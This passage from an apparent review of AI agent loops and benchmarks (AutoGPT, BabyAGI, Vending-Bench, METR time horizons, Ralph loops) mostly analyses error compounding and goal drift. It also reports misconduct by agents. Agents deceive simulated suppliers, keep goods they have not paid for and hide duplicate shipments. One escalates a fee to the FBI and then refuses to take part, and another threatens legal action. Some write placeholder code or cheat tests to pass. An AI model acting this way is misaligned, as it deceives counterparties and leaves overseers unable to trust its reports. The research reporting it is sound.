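Each agent attempted each task once, with the model set to choose the most probable token at every step, so a failure does not prove that the agent could never do the task. An agent that does nearly everything right still fails if it gets a small detail wrong near the end. This strictness is appropriate for testing whether an agent can survive without human help, but it makes the test less useful for estimating how much the agent could do for someone willing to correct it occasionally.

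The test had no human baseline and did not compare the agents with single prompts. Kinniment and colleagues did not take the low score as lasting reassurance, because they expected that further training of existing models could produce much more competent agents. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* tried the same list of tasks with a different scaffold. It left out the last three as probably not worth the time or money, but acknowledged that a definite negative result might have some value.

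### Other loops around the same models

GAIA showed that AutoGPT added almost nothing to GPT-4's performance, but could not show whether this was a weakness of AutoGPT or of loops in general. Two other papers from autumn 2023 compared different loops built on the same model.

Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, tested agents on 15 machine learning tasks, such as improving an image classifier or predicting house prices. They ran AutoGPT, a LangChain ReAct agent and their own agent, all on Anthropic's Claude-1, with 25 runs each and up to 50 actions per run. On most tasks, a run counted as a success if it improved on the starter code by more than 10%, according to the benchmark's project page, *MLAgentBench*.

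The paper's own agent succeeded much more often than the other two on five of the tasks. On the rest, every agent running on Claude-1 had a success rate close to zero, so the scaffolds made no visible difference. The paper gives AutoGPT's success rates only in charts.

Huang and colleagues designed the winning agent for this work. It had special commands for editing code and summarizing long files, and its reply format had fields for the model to record which steps it had finished and to check whether a result was confirmed or made up. AutoGPT's format had neither field. Because the comparison was between a specialized agent and general-purpose ones, the lead is good evidence that a suitable scaffold helps, but weaker evidence about which of the special features was responsible.

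They tested the effect of long-term memory by removing it from their agent. The agent did better without it on the easiest tasks. On the image classifier task, Claude-1 without the memory could beat GPT-4 with it, so changing the scaffold helped more there than switching to a stronger model. The memory generally seemed to help on harder tasks. This pattern fits the doubts AutoGPT's developers had about using long-term memory in short runs.

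With GPT-4, the same agent succeeded almost 90% of the time on a well-known dataset of scientific papers and never on BabyLM, a recent research challenge. Because GPT-4 was expensive, it got 8 runs per job and at most 30 actions. A year later, newer models showed a similar pattern. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best of seven models, Claude 3 Opus, averaged 37.5% success, with 100% on some older datasets and 0% on some recent competitions, so the average depends heavily on how many old datasets are included.

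The other comparison comes from *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a Microsoft framework for building agents that converse with one another. On 120 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, LangChain's ReAct agent and a method in which several copies of a model debate the answer both did worse than plain GPT-4. AutoGen's standard pair of agents did better. One agent wrote a solution, often as a program, and the other ran the program and returned its output or error messages.

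Mathematics problems are a fair test of loops against single prompts because they contain everything needed to solve them, so the plain model is not handicapped by having no web access. Wu and colleagues had an interest in their own framework doing well, and their main results do not include AutoGPT. Still, two loops around GPT-4 scored below a single prompt, and a third scored above it. The better loop gave the model the actual output of a program, which it otherwise lacked. A loop that returns little except the model's own earlier text gives it less to work with and uses more tokens.

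In the 2023 tests, weak models scored near zero on difficult tasks in any scaffold. Stronger models could succeed, and the scaffold could greatly raise or lower their scores. On GAIA, GPT-4 scored 15% with well-chosen tools and 5% in AutoGPT.

### GAIA scores since 2023

Developers have kept using GAIA, so its results show how performance on this kind of task has changed. They usually report scores on either the 300 questions whose answers the researchers kept private or the roughly 165 whose answers are public. *Eliza* (2025), a paper on another agent framework, reports an average of 5% for AutoGPT, compared with 4% for GPT-4 and 29% for an entry based on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

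| Date | System | Questions | Percentage correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AutoGPT with GPT-4 | All 466 | 4.7 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | All 466 | 14.6 |
| October 2024 | Omne, with GPT-4o and o1-preview | Private set | 40.5 |
| October 2025 | HAL Generalist Agent, with Claude Opus 4 | Public set | 64.8 |

The 2024 figure is from *Long Term Memory* (2024), whose Omne system ranked first on the private questions at the time. Omne had four tools, including a web browser and a file reader. For the logical steps, it used o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

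The 2025 figure is from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran 14 models in two scaffolds. Claude Opus 4 got the top score with a high reasoning setting, at a total cost of $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older and cheaper model, came within one question of that score for $122, or about 74 cents for each of the 165 questions. In the other scaffold, Claude Opus 4 ran without the high reasoning setting and got only 57.6%, at a cost of $1,686. That setting alone raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by eight points in a single scaffold, so the scaffolds may explain little of the difference between the two Opus results.

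All of these models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, so 64.8% is best treated as a lower bound on what agents can now score on GAIA. By October 2025 the best systems had closed about two thirds of the gap between AutoGPT's score and the human score. Newer models' scores on the public questions may be inflated, because the answers may be in their training data or the models may find them on the web. Mialon and colleagues also expected some questions to become unanswerable as web pages disappeared, which would lower scores.

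Scores also depend on how many attempts a system gets. The technical report *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) distinguishes success on a single attempt from success on at least one of several. An agent with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would score 50% by the first measure and 87.5% by the second if it had three independent attempts.

Researchers were still using GAIA in 2026. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), a paper on measuring uncertainty in test results, includes a test of GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, on 27 of the Level 1 questions. It uses GAIA partly because an agent that searches the live web can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Mialon and colleagues reported the variation between runs for plain GPT-4 but not for AutoGPT.

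## Why the loops repeated themselves, drifted and failed

Apart from plain mistakes, the logs of the 2023 agents show two recurring patterns of failure, looping and drifting. An agent loops when it repeats the same or an equivalent step without changing its situation. The marathon agent did this when it saved nearly the same table three times. An agent drifts when each new step follows sensibly from the last but the steps serve the objective less and less. BabyAGI drifted when it queued tasks to add satellite images and the like to a weather report it had already written. In the same run, it also looped by searching for the current weather three times.

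Repetition and drift need different remedies. Ordinary code can compare a command with the last few and stop an exact repetition, and in April 2023 *On AutoGPT* called the looping "easy enough to fix". But the agents often varied the wording (the three tables had three file names), so a simple comparison would have missed many of the repeats. Drift is harder to catch because no two steps look alike. Catching it requires judging whether a step still serves the objective, and these programs used the same model to propose the steps and to judge them.

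### Small errors over many steps

Long jobs can fail without any looping or drift. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the job, then a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 95% per step, a 20-step job succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the agent catches and repairs 80% of its errors, only 1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the probability rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%.

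The number of steps at which success becomes as likely as failure is

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 693 |

Xiao had estimated that AutoGPT commonly took 50 steps for a small task. If each step had a 95% chance of success, only about one such run in 13 would succeed. Raising that chance to 99% would let an agent handle jobs five times as long, even though it looks like a small gain on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue that tests on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

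The 95% figure is illustrative and was not measured on AutoGPT. The formula also makes two assumptions that can fail in real runs. The first is that errors are never repaired, but the marathon agent saved an incomplete table and added the missing row two steps later. The second is that an error does not make the next step more likely to fail.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared the idea with data from METR, which had tested many models on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR measures the length of a task by the time a person needs for it. If an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of that time, its success rate declines like a radioactive material,

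*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as the more complicated one METR had used, and took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant rate of failure would imply 6% success at 12 hours, but people succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord warned that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same effect.

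The theory also predicts that an agent can reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a steeper drop, with the lengths for 80% success four to six times shorter than those for 50%. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used the more flexible curve

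*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*),

in which *k* = 1 means a constant rate of failure and a lower *k* means that the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success curves cannot support this conclusion either, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 99% chance of success per step and the other half 80%. Agents then complete 51% of ten-step tasks and 41% of twenty-step tasks. About half the runs fail in the first ten steps, but fewer than a fifth of the remaining runs fail in the next ten. The failure rate falls because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, even though no task has become safer.

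Repeated runs of the same task provide more evidence about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at a 30-minute task should equal the chance of succeeding once at an hour-long task. If the risk rises, success on the long task should be less likely than that. Zhao found no model in METR's data for which this comparison clearly indicated a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the older of two data sets, it indicated a rising risk. Both results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks vary as much in difficulty as short ones. In the newer data set, the result also depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

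Experiments can separate these possibilities more directly. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the necessary knowledge. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

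To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the prompt with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the prompt contained, the worse the model did on turn 100, an effect they called self-conditioning. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct record almost perfectly but still got worse when the record contained errors.

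This probably made matters worse for AutoGPT, which put the model's own replies back into the prompt at every step. For such a program, *p*^*n* would overestimate the chance of success, because *p* falls after the first mistake. The evidence from real tasks is less exact. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and estimated that something similar had happened in about 20% of the GAIA runs, 33% of the WebShop runs and 48% of the ALFWorld runs. They acknowledged that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

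The simple formula *p*^*n* still describes long runs reasonably well, if roughly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 runs and compared several curves for 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric curve, which has the same shape as *p*^*n*, fitted best in 28 of them. The rest had a threshold or cliff, where strong models were nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed.

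### Results that never reach the next prompt

Finished work can look undone to the model if the prompt leaves it out. BabyAGI is the clearest case, since its prompts left out most earlier results. The evidence for this cause is unusually good because anyone can see in the code which text the model never received.

AutoGPT lost text more gradually. Its prompt has room for the last ten steps under the assumptions used above to estimate its costs (2,000 tokens of rules and memories, 500 tokens per step and a limit of 7,000). The model can recover an older result only if the vector store returns it, or if the model saved it to a file and later opens that file. An agent that starts over whenever its first results drop out of the prompt could repeat the same ten or so steps for hours.

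Missing text cannot explain every loop. The marathon agent saved its table in two consecutive steps, even though the first save was almost certainly still in the prompt. Yao and colleagues saw ReAct agents repeat themselves with a complete record of earlier steps in the prompt. Self-conditioning explains these cases better, since a prompt that already contains the same step twice makes a third occurrence more likely.

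The scaffold's author has to choose between showing the model its old mistakes and withholding earlier results it may need. When Sinha and colleagues showed the model only the most recent turns, it made fewer mistakes because it saw fewer of its old ones. That works for a running total, where the latest answer contains everything the model needs. BabyAGI also kept its prompts short, but it left out the findings of earlier tasks, which a report needs.

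*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested memory over much longer runs. Its agent, a basic loop, managed a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered goods from suppliers by email and sent a sub-agent to set prices and restock the machine. The prompt contained the last 30,000 tokens of history, and the agent could also use a notepad, a vector store and a simple database. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used around 25 million tokens. The score was the agent's final net worth.

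| | Average net worth | Worst run | Days until memory filled | Days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 52 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | – | – | Did not stop |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 57 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 32 | 8 |
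| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 111 | 25 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on average than the human player, who had five hours and no practice. But every model had runs that broke down, and on average every model stopped making sales before the simulation ended.

Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits were not to blame, partly because the last two columns have a correlation of only 0.167. Without one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is about 0.8. The higher figure does not prove that memory limits were to blame, since an agent that uses few messages per day will both fill its memory and stop selling on a later day. Still, five of the nine models stopped selling between two and 15 days after their memory filled and old text began to drop out of the prompt, which is when lost information would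 start to matter.

A separate experiment supports their conclusion. They gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. More storage did not help much in other runs either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notepad every day but never read one back. Text lost from memory may have contributed to some of these breakdowns, but it cannot have been the only cause.

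### Checking without outside evidence

Most of the breakdowns in Vending-Bench began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's email. It sent its sub-agent to restock the machine, but the goods often came later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. Waiting or checking the inventory again would have solved the problem. Instead, the agent treated its mistaken assumption as fact and looked for someone to blame or contact.

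This agent did receive an error message, whereas BabyAGI's scaffold had no checks at all. AutoGPT's prompt called for self-criticism, but the model seldom produced any in the marathon run. When a model checks a false statement it has just written, it has only the same prompt and the statement itself to work from.

Researchers were already working on self-correction in 2023. In one method, Self-Refine, a model comments on its own answer and then rewrites it. Another, CRITIC, also gives the model results from tools to base its criticism on. Mathematics tests that autumn suggested that outside results help, since the loop that beat a single prompt was the one that returned a program's actual output.

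Sinha and colleagues tested whether newer models could correct themselves without outside results. At each turn, they told the model to check its previous total and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking used so many tokens that the models filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering hardly improved. They often failed to check the total correctly and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while redoing the sum.

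New errors of this kind can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose a model makes an error with probability *e*, its check repairs a fraction *c* of the errors, and the check also spoils a correct step with probability *f*. The error rate after checking is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If 5% of steps are wrong (*e*) and a check corrects 80% of those errors (*c*) without spoiling any correct steps, the error rate falls to 1% and the chance of completing 20 steps is 82%. If the check also spoils one correct step in 25, the error rate is 4.8% and the chance is only 37%, about what it was without checking. An error message from a program is therefore more useful than an instruction to be self-critical, because the message does not come from the model being checked, although a program that runs without errors may still be wrong.

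These results concern prompts that tell a model to check itself. They are weaker evidence about models trained to notice and fix mistakes. For example, Sinha and colleagues found that when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, wrong answers in the prompt no longer affected them, even if every previous answer was wrong. In their reasoning, the models worked on the new turn without referring back to the old answers.

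### Tasks written from the last result

BabyAGI drifted even though its task creation prompt always contained the objective. New tasks also had to build on the latest result, and every result can be followed up. After looking up a temperature, for example, BabyAGI could add a task to compare it with the historical average, then one to graph the comparison, then one to caption the graph. Nothing removed the tasks that no longer helped, so each digression stayed in the queue and could produce more.

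The logs and the code make this explanation convincing for BabyAGI, although the logs cover only a handful of runs. Researchers have had to build artificial settings to get evidence that models drift even when the objective is in the prompt. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The prompt told the model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. The model then received news articles and emails from colleagues and investors that pushed for the other goal but never directly ordered it to switch.

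The main measure was the share of the budget that went into the right stocks. If a model invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. The researchers repeated each test with 20 random variations.

When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which called the goal the model's "one and only", greatly reduced the drift.

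In another version of the test, which is closer to BabyAGI's problem, the model had to pursue profit temporarily to serve its real goal of reducing emissions, then switch back once the fund reached a certain size. An agent that does research to write a report faces the same kind of switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The models failed more often by keeping stocks they already held than by buying more of them.

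Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the original instructions caused the drift. They replaced the first phase with filler of the same length, and most models drifted much less than before. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with strings of nonsense, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were imitating their past behavior. The researchers called the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

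Newer models have partly overcome the problem. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in the same simulation, and all except the older GPT-4o mini kept to the goal for 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had a newer model take over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason first usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered across the experiments.

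The setting is more artificial than a weather report, where BabyAGI received no emails arguing for satellite images. But Menon and colleagues show that a capable model can drift from its goal because of the history it receives, and in an agent loop the scaffold determines what that history contains. Unclear instructions also caused some of the drift. GPT-5-mini struggled to keep to the goal until the prompt stated that the whole budget, including money already invested, had to serve it.

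In Vending-Bench, the agents drifted without anyone pushing them toward another goal. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread a delivery, decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the model reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote to a supplier every day about goods that had in fact arrived, and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. Each message followed from the one before, but none helped the agents sell drinks. Backlund and Petersson found that runs rarely recovered from such tangents, although one Gemini 2.0 Flash run did so after hundreds of messages, when the model rechecked the date on an email.

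### No test for "finished"

BabyAGI carried on after it had finished its weather report because its loop had no test for success. It had made no serious mistake, and none of the causes above explains this behavior.

An agent without a stopping rule keeps working after it has succeeded, which gives it more chances to fail. In the formula *p*^*n*, the number of steps no longer depends on the job, so the chance of a clean run falls toward zero however good the model is. Extra steps do no harm if they leave the result alone, as with BabyAGI's stored report, though they still use tokens. They can do harm if the agent edits a file or spends money.

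AutoGPT let the model declare the task complete, which works only if the model can tell when it is. A model can also wrongly conclude that it has failed, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it closed its simulated vending business. It treated ten days without sales as failure, but the simulation's code defined failure as ten days without paying the fee. The simulation therefore continued, and the agent spent hundreds of messages refusing to take part.

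Nearly all the measurements in this area come from tasks with a clear end. Programs scored METR's tasks automatically, GAIA's questions have one short answer, and Vending-Bench stops after a fixed number of messages. These measurements therefore provide little evidence about how agents perform on a goal with no end point, such as AutoGPT's original goal of increasing its user's net worth.

*Make Me a Million-Bench*, from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, comes close to that goal. Models think up their own businesses and run them for profit in the real world. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three leading models of late 2026 each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 had lost money when the test ended. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, having spent little and sold nothing. Few people could make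 a new company profitable in 77 hours either, so the losses do not show that the agents had drifted from their goal. The results also depend heavily on when the test ends, because over three days an agent that hardly tries can beat one that invests in a business that would pay off in a year.

### A weak model or a poor scaffold

In April 2023, *On AutoGPT* predicted that people's tinkering would soon reveal which problems were hard for the language model and which only needed better scaffolding. If the model was too weak, a simple loop should start to work with a better model. If the scaffold was at fault, GPT-4 should have done much better in a different program, and a strong model should still fail in the original loop.

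BabyAGI's scaffold did not pass the findings of earlier tasks to the model. A 2026 model in the original program would probably write fewer pointless tasks, but it would still not receive those findings. The 2023 tests also support the scaffold explanation, since GPT-4 answered three times as many GAIA questions with well-chosen plugins as it did in AutoGPT.

Looping despite having a complete record looks more like a weakness of the model. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had not worked, while the later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes. This improvement would be expected if the model was the cause, although the evidence comes from reading transcripts and not from a controlled comparison. In the more tightly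 controlled experiments with running totals, reasoning before each answer removed the effect of past errors without any change to the surrounding program.

Reasoning also let models do much more in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not reliably add up more than six numbers from the dictionary. With it, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy. A step that a 2023 agent loop would have had to split across many prompts can now fit into one, so there are fewer points where the scaffold can lose something.

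Vending-Bench shows the same progress over a longer period. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a later version in which every model tries to run the business for a year, GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, again from a start of $500. These amounts are not directly comparable with the 2025 results. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version is in some ways harder, with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Late deliveries had thrown the earlier models off course, so the gains suggest that the newer ones handle them much better.

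They still fall far short of what the simulation allows. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. The weak-model explanation can account for this gap as easily as the scaffold explanation, because a low score may reflect cautious ordering or poor bargaining rather than losing track of the task. The problems Andon Labs highlighted in its three newest entrants also differed from those of 2023, as all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

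## Task-creating loops with the models of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, programmers again put language models in loops that ran for hours or weeks and let them choose their own tasks, this time mostly to write software. These projects help separate the faults of the model from those of the scaffold, because both had changed since 2023. AI companies had trained the newer models on whole tasks, and scaffold builders (who now often call a scaffold a "harness") had worked out which records and checks a long run needs.

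### Training on whole tasks

GPT-4's training gave it little practice at long tasks. People rarely write down every command they tried, the error it produced and what they did next, so a model trained to imitate their writing has few examples to follow when its own work goes wrong.

Reinforcement learning supplies that practice. Developers run the model in an agent loop on a task whose result software can check, such as a bug in a program that comes with tests. The model makes many attempts, software scores each one, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In a simple version of the method, each attempt changes the model in the direction

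(*R* − *b*) · Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ).

Here π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) is the probability that the model gives action *a*ₜ in context *c*ₜ, in the same notation as for ReAct, and ∇ log π is the change to the model that would raise this probability fastest. *R* is the attempt's score, and *b* is the average score of all attempts at the task. If two of eight attempts fix the bug, *b* is 0.25. Training pushes the model toward the choices in each successful attempt with a weight of 0.75, and away from those in each failed attempt with a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

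The contexts in this formula contain the model's own mistakes. An attempt gets the full score if the model runs the tests, sees an error and fixes it, but nothing if the model repeats a failed command until time runs out. This training therefore directly discourages looping. It should also weaken self-conditioning, in which wrong answers in a prompt make further wrong answers more likely.

But every step in a successful attempt, even a pointless one, gets the same credit, and a shortcut that passes the tests gets the same score as a proper solution. The method also needs results that can be scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check a solution, but is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a new research direction.

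### From one hour to a work week

METR's tests give some idea of how much models have improved without an elaborate scaffold, since METR still uses the 2022 ReAct pattern as one of its scaffolds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, by two Anthropic employees (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), puts the horizon at about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, both in a minimal scaffold. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

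| Model | METR published a figure in | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

The most recent figure is from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, going from GPT-5's horizon to a 40-hour week should take about 15 months, which is how long it took.

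The figures for long tasks are rough. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June 2026, METR could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, a problem that Metavert connects with cheating by the model. A model that has learned to pass tests may pass them without doing the task.

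On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every task. A loop that simply tries again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

METR counts only tasks that can't be trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. A scaffold can therefore take on a project much longer than the model's time horizon if the project can be divided into small tasks and something catches the ones that fail. Four designs from 2025 and 2026 work this way.

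| | Who writes the tasks | What checks the work | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAGI (2023) | Model, after every task | Nothing | An empty queue or the user |
| Ralph loop (July 2025) | Model, by comparing the code with a specification | Compiler and tests | The user |
| Anthropic's feature list (November 2025) | Model, once at the start | Trying each feature in a web browser | Every feature passing |
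| Cursor's browser project (January 2026) | Planner agents, throughout | Compiling the code and, at first, a judge agent | The judge, in the first version |
| C compiler (early 2026) | Each agent, for itself | Test suites and an existing compiler | The user |

### Ralph, or the same prompt forever

The simplest of these loops is the work of the programmer Geoffrey Huntley, who named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. In Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (2025), its purest form is a single line of code:

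```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line sends a file of instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, waits for the agent to stop, and sends the same file again. Claude Code has its own agent loop, so Ralph adds a second loop around it. Each restart begins with an empty context window, so the agent learns what earlier runs did from the files they left, which include the code, a specification and a prioritized list of remaining work.

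Huntley used Ralph to build a programming language called CURSED. The prompt instructed the agent to study the specification and the list, choose the most important item, check whether the code already included it, write it and run the tests. Huntley insisted on one item per run because the model's context window held only about 170,000 tokens and its results got worse as the window filled. He let himself relax the rule as a project progressed, and the prompt he published called for ten items.

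BabyAGI wrote new tasks from its latest result, so one digression led to another. Huntley's agent for CURSED wrote its task list in a separate planning run, by checking the existing code against the specification for anything missing. A pointless feature added the night before therefore gave it no reason to plan similar ones. BabyAGI's prompt also forbade removing tasks, whereas Huntley's agent deleted finished items. Huntley watched the list "like a hawk", and often threw it all away and had the agent write a new one.

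The compiler and tests gave the agent outside evidence of whether its work was correct, which the 2023 loops had mostly lacked. BabyAGI could report weather data it had never looked up, but a coding agent that calls a function it has not written gets an error. Huntley called anything that rejects bad code "back pressure" and thought it had to be fast because the agent would need many attempts.

Some bad work still got through. The agent sometimes missed existing code in its search and wrote a second version. It also wrote placeholder code that compiled but did not do the job. Huntley blamed the models' training, writing that "the reward function is compiling code". He added a line demanding full implementations that ended "DO IT OR I WILL YELL AT YOU". When the model ignored it, he ran more loops to find the placeholders and put them on the list.

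Some mornings the code no longer compiled, and he had to decide whether to rescue the night's work or discard it. One of his worst mistakes was in the specification, which defined the same keyword for two opposing purposes, and he noticed it only after a month. Tests based on a faulty specification can't reveal that kind of mistake, because the code may match the specification.

Ralph has no test for whether its work is finished. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) recalls Huntley describing "overbaking", where a loop left running too long adds strange extras, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. BabyAGI's plan to add satellite images to a weather report showed much the same fault, but Ralph could write the code for its extras.

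CURSED launched in September 2025 with a standard library and a compiler written in CURSED itself. Huntley had gone through versions in two other languages before settling on Zig. He expected Ralph to get a new project about 90% done, said it needed an experienced engineer to guide it, and would not use it on an existing codebase.

Dex's own runs suggest that much depends on that guidance. For a personal productivity tool, Dex wrote half a page, let Ralph turn it into specifications and let another Ralph build from them, without reading the specifications or the code. The result "sucked", and the specifications were far from what Dex wanted. For another job, Dex spent an hour writing coding standards, half of it with an experienced engineer, and then let Ralph rework a codebase for six hours. The team liked the result but could not merge it because it conflicted with other people's changes.

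In December 2025, Anthropic released a Ralph plugin that stops after a maximum number of rounds or when the agent makes a "completion promise", a statement it may make only when it is true. If the agent tries to stop earlier, the plugin sends it back to work. *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* objects to the plugin's instructions, which forbid a false promise even if the agent believes the task is impossible. Without a limit on rounds, an agent with an impossible task would have no honest way to stop. Dex complained that the plugin kept everything in one session and summarized it as it grew. For Dex, the point of Ralph was to give each small piece of work a fresh context window.

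### A list on which every feature starts as failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes a problem that AutoGPT's users would have recognized. Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop across many context windows, could not build a good web application from a one-line goal such as "build a clone of claude.ai". The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would see how much already existed and declare the job done too early. Like BabyAGI, which kept running after it had finished, the agent had no definition of "finished" to check its work against.

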